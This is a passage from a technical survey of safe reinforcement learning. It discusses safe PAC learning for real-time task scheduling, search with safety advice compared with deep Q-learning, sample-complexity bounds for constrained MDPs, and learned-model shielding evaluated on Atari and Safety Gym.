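When there are hard tasks, the program can no longer freely choose which job to run and observe. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call a class of systems safely PAC learnable if some program can learn all the distributions to any accuracy ε, with any confidence 1 − κ, while never missing a hard deadline. The class is safely and efficiently PAC learnable if the learning time is also polynomial in 1/ε, 1/κ and the size of the task descriptions.

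Hard tasks are easy to learn because every safe schedule finishes all their jobs, so the program can observe their running times whatever else it does. Jobs of soft tasks may run out of time, and the program then doesn't see how long they would have taken.

The study gives an example with one hard and one soft task. A hard job arrives every four ticks, is due two ticks later, and needs both of those ticks to finish. A soft job arrives every three ticks, is also due two ticks later, and needs one or two ticks. The arrival pattern repeats every 12 ticks.

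| Soft job arrives at | Ticks before its deadline | Taken by the hard task | Left for the soft job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | none |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 | one |
| 6 | 6 and 7 | none | two |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | 9 | one |

Only the job that arrives at tick 6 is certain to finish. Counting every job that happens to finish would distort the estimate. Suppose half of all soft jobs need one tick and half need two. The jobs at ticks 3 and 9 finish only if they are short, so 75% of the finished jobs would be short. The program avoids this error by counting only jobs that it can finish however long they take.

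The weaker of the study's two conditions requires every soft task to have a safe state in which a new job arrives and the scheduler can guarantee to finish it without endangering a hard deadline. The program first learns the hard tasks under any safe schedule. Then, for each soft task, it picks safe actions at random until it reaches such a state, runs the new job to completion and records the running time, repeating this until it has enough samples.

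Random choices are sure to reach such a state eventually, because no safe action has irreversible consequences. The scheduler cannot influence when jobs arrive, and any sequence of arrivals that has occurred can occur again. If every task keeps repeating its own sequence, all tasks will eventually produce a new job at once, as they did at the start. The system can therefore return to its initial state from every safe state, so the safe part of the MDP is a single end component. By Theorem 2, every system that meets the weaker condition is safely PAC learnable.

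Theorem 2 sets no time limit, because the right moment may depend on how the arrivals of many tasks line up. For example, ten tasks with fixed gaps of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 ticks between jobs all produce a job at the same time only once every 6.5 billion ticks or so.

The stronger condition rules out such delays. From every safe state, the scheduler must be able to reach, within K ticks, a state from which it can meet all future deadlines of the chosen soft task as well as those of the hard tasks. K must be polynomial in the size of the task descriptions. Under this condition, Theorem 3 guarantees safe learning within T + m(T + K) ticks, where m is the number of soft tasks, n is the number of all tasks and

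T = a · d · ⌈ln(4dn/κ) / (2ε²)⌉

For a system with four hard and 12 soft tasks, and the same values of a, d, ε and κ, this comes to about 1.2 million ticks plus 12K, which is small for an MDP with 10³⁰ states.

The system in the table meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one, because the scheduler can never protect all future soft jobs. Learning is still fast because a usable job arrives every 12 ticks, which means the 1,754 samples needed for ε = κ = 0.05 take about 21,000 ticks. The stronger condition is therefore sufficient for fast learning but not necessary.

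Even the weaker condition is not always necessary for learning the distribution. The two-task example with a mean cost of 2 does not meet it, because no safe schedule ever gives the soft job two ticks. But a job that is unfinished after one tick must need two, so the program could learn the distribution from unfinished jobs, which the study does not count as samples.

A program can check either condition in time polynomial in the size of the safe part of the MDP. That part grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so the check is infeasible for the largest systems in the study.

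### From a good model to a good schedule

The safety game uses only the deadlines and the lists of possible running times and arrival gaps. A scheduler that follows the game's solution is therefore certain to meet every hard deadline, even if the learned probabilities are badly wrong.

As with any safety game, the lists must be complete. If a hard job is supposed to need at most two ticks but sometimes needs three, the scheduler may start it too late.

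The mean cost does depend on the estimates. Let N be the number of states in which the scheduler makes a decision, π_min the smallest positive probability in the task system and β the permitted loss in mean cost. Theorem 4 states that if the program has learned every distribution to within

ε ≤ β · π_min / (8N + β · π_min)

then, with confidence 1 − κ, the best schedule for the learned model has a mean cost within β of the true optimum.

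The proof adapts a result from Chatterjee's *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011). Under a fixed policy, the long-run value of a model with N states is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most N. If every probability is wrong by a factor of at most 1 + x, each polynomial is wrong by a factor of at most (1 + x)^N, and their ratio by a factor of at most (1 + x)^(2N). For small x, this is an error of about 2Nx. If a probability of at least π_min has an absolute error of ε, x is at most ε/π_min, which is why both N and π_min appear in the theorem.

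Chatterjee also shows that the two models must agree on which transitions are possible. Suppose one model gives an agent probability 0 of leaving its starting state at each step, so the agent stays there forever. If the true probability is one in a million, the agent is certain to leave eventually, so a tiny error completely changes the long-run result. In the scheduling problem, the lists of possible values prevent this kind of error.

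Because of N, the theorem is useless for large systems. With 10²⁰ states and β = π_min = 0.1, it calls for an ε of about 1.25 × 10⁻²³. Hoeffding's formula then requires more than 3 × 10⁴⁵ samples. A computer that had collected a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10²⁶.

The actual requirement may be even stricter for two reasons, though neither matters much next to a factor of 10²⁰. First, each transition probability is a product of up to 2n task probabilities, and by another lemma in the study, their errors can add up to about 2nε when the probabilities are close to 1. The formula in Theorem 4 doesn't account for this. Second, Chatterjee's result assumes rewards of at most 1. If 12 soft tasks can each incur a cost of 10 in the same tick, the costs and β must first be divided by 120.

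Busatto-Gaston and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not learn to the point where their guarantees hold. They wanted to see how quickly the learned model approaches the real one in practice. For a system with one hard task, two soft tasks and about 10⁴ states, they used Storm to compute the optimal mean cost in the learned model at intervals during learning. It was close to the true optimum of 0.068 within 900 ticks. For a system of this size, Theorem 4 would require more than 3 × 10¹³ samples to get within 0.1 of the optimum, a margin larger than the optimum itself.

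This experiment is encouraging but indirect. It measures what the best schedule's cost would be if the learned model were correct, and that cost can be lower than the true optimum. A direct test would run the learned schedule on the real system and measure its cost.

The dependence on N may come from the method of proof. Chatterjee's example, in which the bound is nearly exact, is not a scheduling problem, and task systems have a special structure. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) proved that regret in a factored MDP can grow polynomially with the number of parameters, which may be exponentially smaller than the number of states. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knows the best policy. Their result does not include hard safety constraints, but it suggests that good performance need not take 10⁴⁵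 samples.

A program can also compute a guarantee from the data it has, instead of working out in advance how much data it needs. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes a method that learns each part of the model separately and plans for the worst case that fits the data. After any number of samples, the method gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in the real MDP, at a chosen confidence level.

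Theorem 4 also assumes that a program can find an optimal schedule for the learned model. In the study's tests, Storm timed out on a system with five soft tasks. For larger systems, even a perfect model would not provide a schedule with a proved cost.

### Two kinds of safe advice

For these systems, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search with selection advice. At every tick, the program searches up to 30 ticks ahead. A complete tree of that depth would have about a billion (2³⁰) states, but the program adds only 500 to its tree and runs 100 random simulations from each.

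One form of advice is the most permissive safe scheduler, the most permissive strategy in the safety game. Unlike the three-step advice in Pac-Man, it always leaves a safe action available, so the guarantee lasts forever. It also keeps every safe schedule, including the best one.

A program has to compute this scheduler in advance. The game can leave out the soft tasks, because a soft job delays a hard one only if the scheduler chooses to run it. If all 16 tasks in the largest system are about the same size, the four hard tasks alone have around 30 million combinations instead of 10³⁰. But the computation still becomes too large as the number of hard tasks grows.

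The alternative is a classic rule called earliest deadline first (EDF), which needs no preparation. The processor always runs the hard job with the nearest deadline, and runs soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. If any schedule can meet all the hard deadlines, EDF does too.

EDF can make soft jobs miss their deadlines unnecessarily. Suppose a hard job that needs one tick and is due in five arrives together with a soft job that needs two ticks and is due in two. The most permissive scheduler allows the soft job to go first, so both jobs can finish on time. EDF runs the hard job first, and the soft job misses its deadline. More simulations would not help, because the EDF advice has removed the better schedule from the search tree.

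### Search against deep Q-learning

The study compared the search with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns from experience to predict the long-run reward of each action. It tested each method in three versions. The first had only a very large penalty for missing a hard deadline. The second could take only the actions allowed by the most permissive safe scheduler, and the third only those allowed by EDF. These restrictions are called advice when applied to the search and a shield when applied to the network.

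The table gives the average cost over 600 ticks. "Alone" means without advice or a shield, and "missed" means the method missed at least one hard deadline. The sizes of the largest systems are estimates.

| Hard and soft tasks | States | Optimum (Storm) | Search alone | Search, most permissive | Search, EDF | Deep Q alone | Deep Q, most permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 10⁵ | 0.38 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.56 | – |
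| 0 and 5 | 10⁶ | timeout | 0 | – | – | 0.13 | – |
| 0 and 10 | 10¹⁸ | timeout | 0 | – | – | 0.96 | – |
| 1 and 2, fixed arrivals | 10² | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 10⁴ | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 10⁵ | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.49 | missed | 0.47 |
| 2 and 1 | 10⁴ | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.20 | missed | 0.02 |
| 2 and 5 | 10¹⁰ | timeout | 3.44 | 1.93 | 2.14 | missed | 2.39 |
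| 3 and 6 | 10¹⁴ | timeout | 4.17 | 2.88 | 2.97 | missed | 3.42 |
| 2 and 10 | 10²² | timeout | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | missed | 1.42 |
| 4 and 12 | 10³⁰ | timeout | 2.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | missed | 2.68 |

Deep Q-learning without a shield missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had them, despite the large penalty. The search without advice missed none in 600 ticks, but that is too few to rule out rare failures. If failures were independent, a rate of about one missed hard deadline every 200 ticks would still be consistent with this result.

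Advice also greatly reduced the search's costs in every system with hard tasks. One likely reason is that a very large penalty makes the smaller costs of missing soft deadlines hard to tell apart, as in the earlier example of the shortcut and the detour. With advice, the search needs no penalty and can use all its simulations to compare safe schedules.

On the largest system, search with the most permissive scheduler had an average cost of 1.2, compared with 2.68 for the shielded network. With EDF, the figures were 1.3 and 2.87. The gap was wider with two hard and ten soft tasks. On the small systems, the two methods performed about equally well, though the network was slightly better with one hard and two soft tasks. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. If a missed deadline costs 10, as in the two-task example, the difference between 0.45 and 0.47 is about one missed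 deadline in 600 ticks.

Where Storm could compute the optimal cost, the search's cost was often well above it. With four soft tasks, the search's cost was 0.52, compared with an optimum of 0.38. With one hard and two soft tasks, even the most permissive advice led to twice the optimal cost. No exact value exists for the large systems, so how far the search was from optimal there is unknown.

Deep Q-learning was also a weak baseline. Its network had two layers of 64 units, and in most tests it trained for only 10,000 ticks. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues did train it for several million ticks on the system with ten soft tasks, where it still performed much worse than the search. But the search had a model of the system and could simulate many possible futures before each decision, while the network had to learn from the single sequence of events it experienced.

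The comparison omits a simpler baseline, EDF for all tasks without search. It would run hard jobs first, then soft jobs in order of their deadlines. The search missed no deadlines on the systems with five and ten soft tasks, so it may be possible to meet all the deadlines there. If so, EDF alone would also have had a cost of 0, in much less time.

The search's slowness is a serious obstacle to using it. Each decision took between one and four minutes on a laptop, so scheduling 600 ticks took between 10 and 40 hours. The program was written in Python, and the researchers expected faster code and parallel computing to help considerably. For a processor that switches between programs many times per second, the search would have to run at least several thousand times faster. The trained network could make decisions much faster than the search.

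### Trips that cannot be interrupted

Taking minutes per decision might be acceptable for scheduling vehicles. In *Scheduling for Urban Air Mobility using Safe Learning*, Murthy, Neogi and Bharadwaj (2022) applied the method to air taxis, where some trips have hard deadlines and others have soft ones. They assumed that a vehicle must finish one trip before starting another.

Under this assumption, EDF no longer guarantees safety. Suppose a soft trip of three ticks is waiting and no hard trip has been requested, so EDF starts the soft trip. One tick later, a request arrives for a hard trip that takes two ticks and must finish within three. The vehicle is busy for two more ticks, so the hard trip finishes one tick late. A safe scheduler would have kept the vehicle idle. Murthy and colleagues therefore removed unsafe actions by working backwards from the bad states, and used EDF only to choose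 actions in the simulations. A poor choice in a simulation can raise the cost but cannot cause a missed hard deadline. In their tests, simulations with EDF led to much lower costs than simulations with random actions.

Murthy and colleagues also used the sampling formula from the 2021 study. For 1,000 samples of a two-valued distribution, it gives an error of at most 0.061 with 90% confidence. They describe the whole estimated MDP as within 6.07% of the real one, but the formula only limits the error in each probability of a single distribution. It does not directly bound the cost of a schedule, which is the harder problem that Theorem 4 addresses.

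The study's models were tiny, with 18 to 219 states. Value iteration still took about 85 minutes on one with 131 states, far longer than a dedicated model checker would normally need. The search does not slow down as the number of states grows, but the program must first list every state to remove the unsafe actions.

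## How many samples a safe near-optimal policy needs, from 2021

The cost guarantee in the scheduling study assumes that the smallest transition probability is known. Two papers from 2021 explain why a guarantee usually needs an assumption like this. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied PAC guarantees for which the number of samples depends only on ε, κ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that such a guarantee is possible for a temporal-logic goal only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has met the goal. "Stay on the road for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never crash" and "eventually reach the base" do not. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that such a guarantee is impossible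 for goals such as "never crash".

### Two models that look the same

Suppose a robot is in a room with two buttons. On each press, nothing happens with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one button opens the exit and the other drops the robot into a pit. The robot knows neither p nor which button is which, so it could be in either of two MDPs. In both, with probability 1, always pressing the exit button eventually opens the exit and always pressing the other eventually drops the robot into the pit.

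Until something happens, the two MDPs produce identical observations. The probability that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)^N, and the algorithm can then only guess. In at least one of the two MDPs it will guess wrong at least half of the time. For its total failure probability to be at most κ, it therefore needs

N ≥ ln(2κ) / ln(1 − p)

With κ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 presses for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The model always has three states and two actions, so no sample count based only on its size is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on a similar model, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of runs.

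The proof by Alur and colleagues has a similar structure. To illustrate, a robot can stay on one ledge forever or move to another and stay there. One of the ledges has a tiny probability of giving way at each step, so a robot that stays on it will eventually fall. The other ledge is always safe. An arbitrarily small error in one transition probability can therefore change a policy's risk from 0 to 1.

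Checking a finished policy can be just as hard if its runs may go on indefinitely. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, studied proofs that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. Such a proof assigns every state a nonnegative number, which must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the agent reaches the target. Without further information about the MDP, no algorithm can learn or check such a proof from a number of samples that depends only on the model's size and the required confidence. An algorithm can learn one if it knows a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities.

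### Ways around the impossibility

Statistical model checking also uses that lower bound, p_min. If p is known to be at least 0.001, the robot needs only about 3,000 presses to see an effect with 95% probability. But the bound has to come from knowledge of the system, because the rarest transition may not have appeared in the data.

A finite horizon removes the need for p_min, because very rare events hardly matter within it. Suppose the robot has only 100 presses and the margin ε is 0.01. If p is below 0.0001, the chance that at least one of them has an effect is less than 1%, so every policy is near-optimal. If p is at least 0.0001, about 30,000 test presses are enough to see an effect with 95% probability. However, the guarantee does not cover anything after step 100.

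Discounting has a similar effect. Alur and colleagues note that small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in discounted reward. But discounting also makes a late crash count for little, as in the earlier example of discounted costs. If the weak ledge gives way with probability 0.0001 per step, γ is 0.99, and falling carries a penalty of 1, the expected discounted penalty is just under 0.01. An algorithm with a margin of 0.01 may therefore choose that ledge.

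Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, kept the infinite horizon and measured how quickly a run shows its long-term behaviour. Their measure, the ε-recurrence time T, is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has entered a group of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them at least twice. Given T, their algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/κ. Like Fu and Topcu's algorithm, it estimates each transition probability to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states, but it does not need to know in advance which transitions are possible.

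The user must supply T, which is usually unknown. T is the maximum over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so one slow policy can make T large even if nobody would use that policy. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound on T from p_min, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In their grid example with 12 states, T is 19, while the bound for p_min = 0.2 is about 22 billion.

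Their program took about 40 minutes on this grid, with ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.1. The formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state that matters. Even then, the theorem only guarantees a success probability within 6ε, or 0.3, of the optimum. Perez and colleagues found an optimal policy in every run, so far fewer samples are probably enough.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, let the user set a limit ℓ on a policy's expected conditional distance. This is the average number of steps the policy takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as 0. If half of the runs arrive after 10 steps and the rest never do, the distance is 5. The algorithm finds a policy that is near-optimal among those whose distance is at most ℓ.

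This guarantee holds in every finite MDP, but a policy that satisfies it may be far from the true optimum. Suppose p is one in a million in the room with two buttons, and ℓ is 1,000. Always pressing the right button has a distance of a million, so it is not allowed. A policy can meet the limit by switching to the wrong button after about 45,000 presses, but the best such policy, which the algorithm would count as optimal, reaches the exit only about 4% of the time.

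The number of samples needed is on the order of n⁶ · A · ℓ³ / ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 10 states, four actions, ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is already 4 × 10¹⁵. Svoboda and colleagues leave experiments and pure safety goals to future work. Their method can still handle a trip that must end at the base without a crash, if the model treats a crash as a state the agent can never leave. It then maximises the probability of arriving, and treats a crash the same as a trip that never ends. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the same measure to games, where an opponent makes some of the moves.

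Without any such parameter, an algorithm can still converge in the limit. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. It runs in stages, and stage k uses the guess that p_min is at least 1/2^k. If the true value is 0.0001, the guess is correct from stage 14 onwards. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some stage onwards is exactly optimal. That stage also depends on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Users don't know this gap, so they can't tell when the algorithm has reached that stage.

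### Samples for a constrained MDP

Research on constrained MDPs often uses discounting or a finite horizon, so its sample bounds don't depend on p_min. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that can start from any state. Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often and builds an estimated model from the samples. It then adjusts a penalty on cost step by step, as CC-POMCP does, and finds the best policy for each penalty. It returns a mixture of these policies, from which the agent picks one at random before it starts.

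With S states and A actions, if the final policy may exceed the limit on expected discounted cost by up to ε, the program needs on the order of

S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is the same as for an MDP without a cost limit. If the final policy must respect the limit exactly, the number becomes

S · A / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ²)

Here ζ is the slack, the difference between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in this second case.

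In a model with 1,000 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the discounted totals of rewards and costs are at most 10 if each is at most 1 per step. With ε = 1, the first formula gives 4 million samples. The second gives 400 million if the slack is 1 and 40 billion if it is 0.1.

The weaker guarantee may be useless when the cost represents a crash. With a limit of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it allows a crash probability of 0.15. A user can choose a smaller margin for cost than for reward, but this takes more samples.

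### Why slack matters

A program has to use a lower limit than the real one to stay within it despite errors in its model. In the earlier example, the short route earns 10 with a crash probability of 0.1, and the long one earns 6 without risk. With a limit of 0.05, the long route leaves a slack of 0.05. If the estimated risk could be off by 0.01, the program uses a limit of 0.04, takes the short route 40% of the time and earns 7.6 on average instead of 8.

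Now suppose that the long route crashes with probability 0.04, which leaves a slack of only 0.01. The best policy takes the short route one time in six and earns about 6.67. A program that limits the crash probability to 0.04 must always take the long route, so the same error of 0.01 removes the entire benefit of the short one.

The general argument explains both extra factors in the second formula. Suppose the estimated cost may be wrong by e. Starting from the best policy, the agent can lower its expected cost by e if it switches to the safest policy with probability e/ζ. This reduces its expected reward by at most (e/ζ) · 1/(1 − γ), since no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). To keep this loss within ε, e must be at most ε · ζ · (1 − γ). The number of samples grows with 1/e², which adds the factors 1/ζ² and 1/(1 − γ)².

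The program also needs at least a rough value of ζ. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2, using a number of extra samples that again grows with 1/ζ². If the slack ζ is 0, both the original and the extra sample counts are infinite.

Slack plays the same role in related problems. For several cost limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes the policy whose smallest margin is largest and uses that margin as the slack. One tight limit can therefore increase the number of samples needed for the whole problem. For average reward over an infinite run, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has a factor of 1/ζ² in its bound for policies that must respect the limit. That bound replaces 1/(1 − γ) with constants that describe how slowly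 the system settles into its long-run behaviour.

### Safe afterwards or safe throughout

A robot that learns in the real world has to travel to each state it samples, and its mistakes on the way have real consequences. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that an agent learning over repeated episodes of H steps needs on the order of S · A · H³/ε² episodes if its final policy may exceed the limit by ε, and S · A · H⁵/(ε² · ζ²) if the policy must stay within the limit. These are the same expressions as for learning with a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

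Both results concern the agent's final policy. To encourage exploration, the algorithm underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so it may exceed the limit while it is learning. Liu and colleagues also bound the total violation, but in their total, cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. With a limit of 0.05, 100 episodes with a crash probability of 0.1 and 100 with a crash probability of zero give a total violation of zero. A stricter measure, which they cite from earlier work, adds up only the amounts above the limit.

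Learning without violations requires some knowledge of what is safe. Suppose a delivery robot already has a policy with a crash probability of 0.01, and the limit is 0.05. Before each trip, it could choose at random whether to try a new policy, doing so with probability 0.04. Even if the new policy always crashed, the crash probability before the choice would be 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.0496. Every trip, including the first, stays within the limit, but the robot explores on only about one trip in 25 and may well crash when it does.

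More refined algorithms also start from a known safe policy. Liu and colleagues cite one whose total regret after K episodes is of order

√(S² · A · H⁶ · K) / (b − c₀)

where b is the cost limit and c₀ is the expected cost of the known policy. With 1,000 states, four actions, episodes of 10 steps and b − c₀ = 1, the average loss per episode falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10¹² episodes. For a final policy within 1 of the optimum, the bound of Liu and colleagues for strict limits gives 400 million episodes if ζ is also 1. They attribute part of the older algorithm's large regret bound to a loose step in its analysis, so the real price of safe learning may be smaller.

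A risk-budget shield also works from the first episode, but it needs a model of every transition that affects safety, whereas these algorithms need only one safe policy and its cost.

### Replacing states by features

All of these bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of states. For the small Pac-Man grid, with 10¹⁶ states, the weaker guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues would require about 4 × 10¹⁹ samples at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. A simulator producing a billion samples per second would need more than 1,000 years to generate them.

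Linear features can remove the number of states from such bounds. A designer describes each action in each state by d known numbers, φ₁(s, a) to φ_d(s, a), and assumes that

P(s, a, s′) = φ₁(s, a) · μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · μ_d(s′)

The functions μ₁ to μ_d are unknown, but they depend only on the next state. Rewards and costs must also be weighted sums of the features. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, its average after action a is

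Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) = φ₁(s, a) · w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) · w_d

where w_i is the sum of μ_i(s′) · V(s′) over all next states. The program therefore has to estimate only d weights for each step of the horizon, and data from one state helps it to estimate values in others. The dimension d replaces the numbers of states and actions in the sample bounds.

Liu and colleagues cite a recent algorithm for constrained MDPs with linear features. Its regret and constraint violations both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, even by the stricter measure. Liu and colleagues' own 2026 bounds do not cover features.

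The assumption is very restrictive because even simple movement can force d to be large. If a robot can move reliably to each of 1,000 squares from a neighbouring square, the transition table has 1,000 rows that each contain a single 1, all in different columns. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so d must be at least 1,000. In Pac-Man, a move onto an empty square leaves the arrangement of pills unchanged, so such moves from different arrangements cannot lead to the same state. The small grid has roughly 10⁹ arrangements, so d would have to be about that large.

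A different linear assumption suits Pac-Man better. Suppose the designer knows that a ghost sometimes moves randomly and sometimes chases Pac-Man, but not how often it does each. The true transition probabilities are then a weighted average of two known models, and only the weight is unknown, whatever the size of the grid. If every observed move revealed which rule the ghost had followed, about 18,400 moves would be enough to estimate the weight to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

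Even this may not be accurate enough to bound the risk. An error of e in the weight changes the risk over 300 steps by up to 300e. Guaranteeing the risk to within 0.01 takes about 1.7 billion observed moves by Hoeffding's formula.

Data can show that a linear assumption is wrong, but cannot confirm it for states the agent has never visited, which are almost all the states in a model with 10¹⁶ of them. Rare events cause the same difficulty even in states the agent visits often. A model that gives both ledges the same features, and therefore the same risk, will fit every observation until one of the ledges collapses.

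## Learned simulators and critics in place of a known model, from 2021

The shields described so far need a list of possible transitions, and most also need their probabilities. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that sees only camera images. A neural network can learn to predict what will happen next, or how dangerous an action is, as long as someone labels the bad states the agent reaches. But its errors rarely have a proven bound.

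### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding. It uses a world model, a set of neural networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. The networks also predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, and an extra output predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. Before each action, the program simulates 10 or 20 futures of two to six steps. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, it checks the other actions, and if none passes, it picks one at random.

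An untrained network may label every state unsafe, which would stop the agent from exploring. The agent also has to enter unsafe states to learn to recognize them. For these reasons, He and colleagues left the shield off at first and switched it on gradually.

In a grid world with a fixed layout, the trained agent entered 0.3 unsafe cells per episode, compared with 2.25 for an agent without a shield. With random layouts, the figures were 4.5 and 33.7. The shield made little difference during training on the random layouts, with about 14,000 violations compared with 15,300 without it. A shield with access to the real simulator prevented all violations. He and colleagues acknowledge that latent shielding gives up the formal guarantee.

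### Simulating the agent's own future

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restored a guarantee under an assumption about the world model. Their earlier *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) had lacked a bound for learned models. In their experiments, the shield works as follows:

1. Start from the current latent state, take the proposed action, and let the agent's policy choose all later actions. Simulate 512 futures this way.
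2. Count the futures that avoid bad states for 30 steps. The program simulates only 15 steps and uses a critic, a network that estimates later cost, to judge the rest.
3. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, let a backup policy choose. The program trains this policy only to avoid bad states.

The permitted risk over 30 steps is 10%, and the 99% requirement leaves a margin ε of 0.09 for errors in the estimate. This shield estimates the risk of one particular policy, whereas a δ-shield assumes the safest possible behaviour after the proposed action. With a perfect simulator, 328 futures are therefore enough, by Hoeffding's formula, to estimate the risk to within ε with 99% confidence, however many states there are.

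With a learned simulator, the proof reserves half of the margin for sampling error and half for model error. The number of futures m must then satisfy

m ≥ 2 · ln(2/κ) / ε²

which is 1,309 futures for κ = 0.01. The experiments used 512, which by the same inequality gives a confidence of only about 75% instead of 99%.

### How model error enters the guarantee

More simulations cannot correct an error in the world model. Let e be the largest difference, over all states and all possible events, between the true and the predicted probability of that event at the next step. Each step can add at most e to the error in the risk, so over n steps

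true risk ≤ simulated risk + sampling error + n · e

An allowed action has a simulated risk of at most 0.01. If the sampling error is at most 0.045 and n is 30, the guaranteed limit of 0.1 holds only if e is at most 0.0015. With e = 0.01, the limit rises to 0.355. When e is above about 0.03, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, state the condition as a KL divergence (another measure of the difference between two distributions) of at most ε²/(2n²) in every state, or 0.0000045 here. They call this assumption quite strong and note that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space, although accuracy in the states that matter for safety might be enough.

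For a model small enough to store as a table, the 2023 work also bounds the number of trials needed to reach a given error. On a grid where each move has four possible outcomes, the formula requires about 57 million trials of each action in a single state for an error of 0.0015. By comparison, the Atari agents had 10 million steps in total.

For agents that see images, another theorem shows that the error in predicting the real state is no larger than the error in predicting the latent state if the latent state keeps all the relevant information from the past. Training reduces the latent-state error on the data the agent has collected, but does not guarantee that it is below 0.0015, least of all in unfamiliar states.

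Even with a perfect model, the guarantee has two gaps. When the shield rejects an action, safety depends on the backup policy, which also has to be learned. The limit on risk covers only the next 30 steps, so the risk over a longer run can be much higher.

### Atari and Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games with hand-written safety rules. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine had to avoid enemy hits and manage its oxygen. The table shows the number of violations during a single training run for each game. All three agents use the same world model, and the third learns with a Lagrangian method, which applies an adjustable penalty for violations.

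| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

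The reduction ranges from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. Scores also rose in three games, probably because avoiding damage helps a player to score. In Enduro, two agents without a shield or a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. With only one run per game, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives to a series of targets and must avoid hazards on the way. The shortest route often leads through a hazard, so safety and reward conflict. The original shield gave very uneven results. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies worked against each other, with the agent repeatedly heading for the hazard and the backup policy repeatedly braking. They therefore added a penalty for violations to the agent's training. The table compares this version with a penalty method that has no shield, with results averaged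 over five runs.

| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty only | Reward, shield | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, easier course | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

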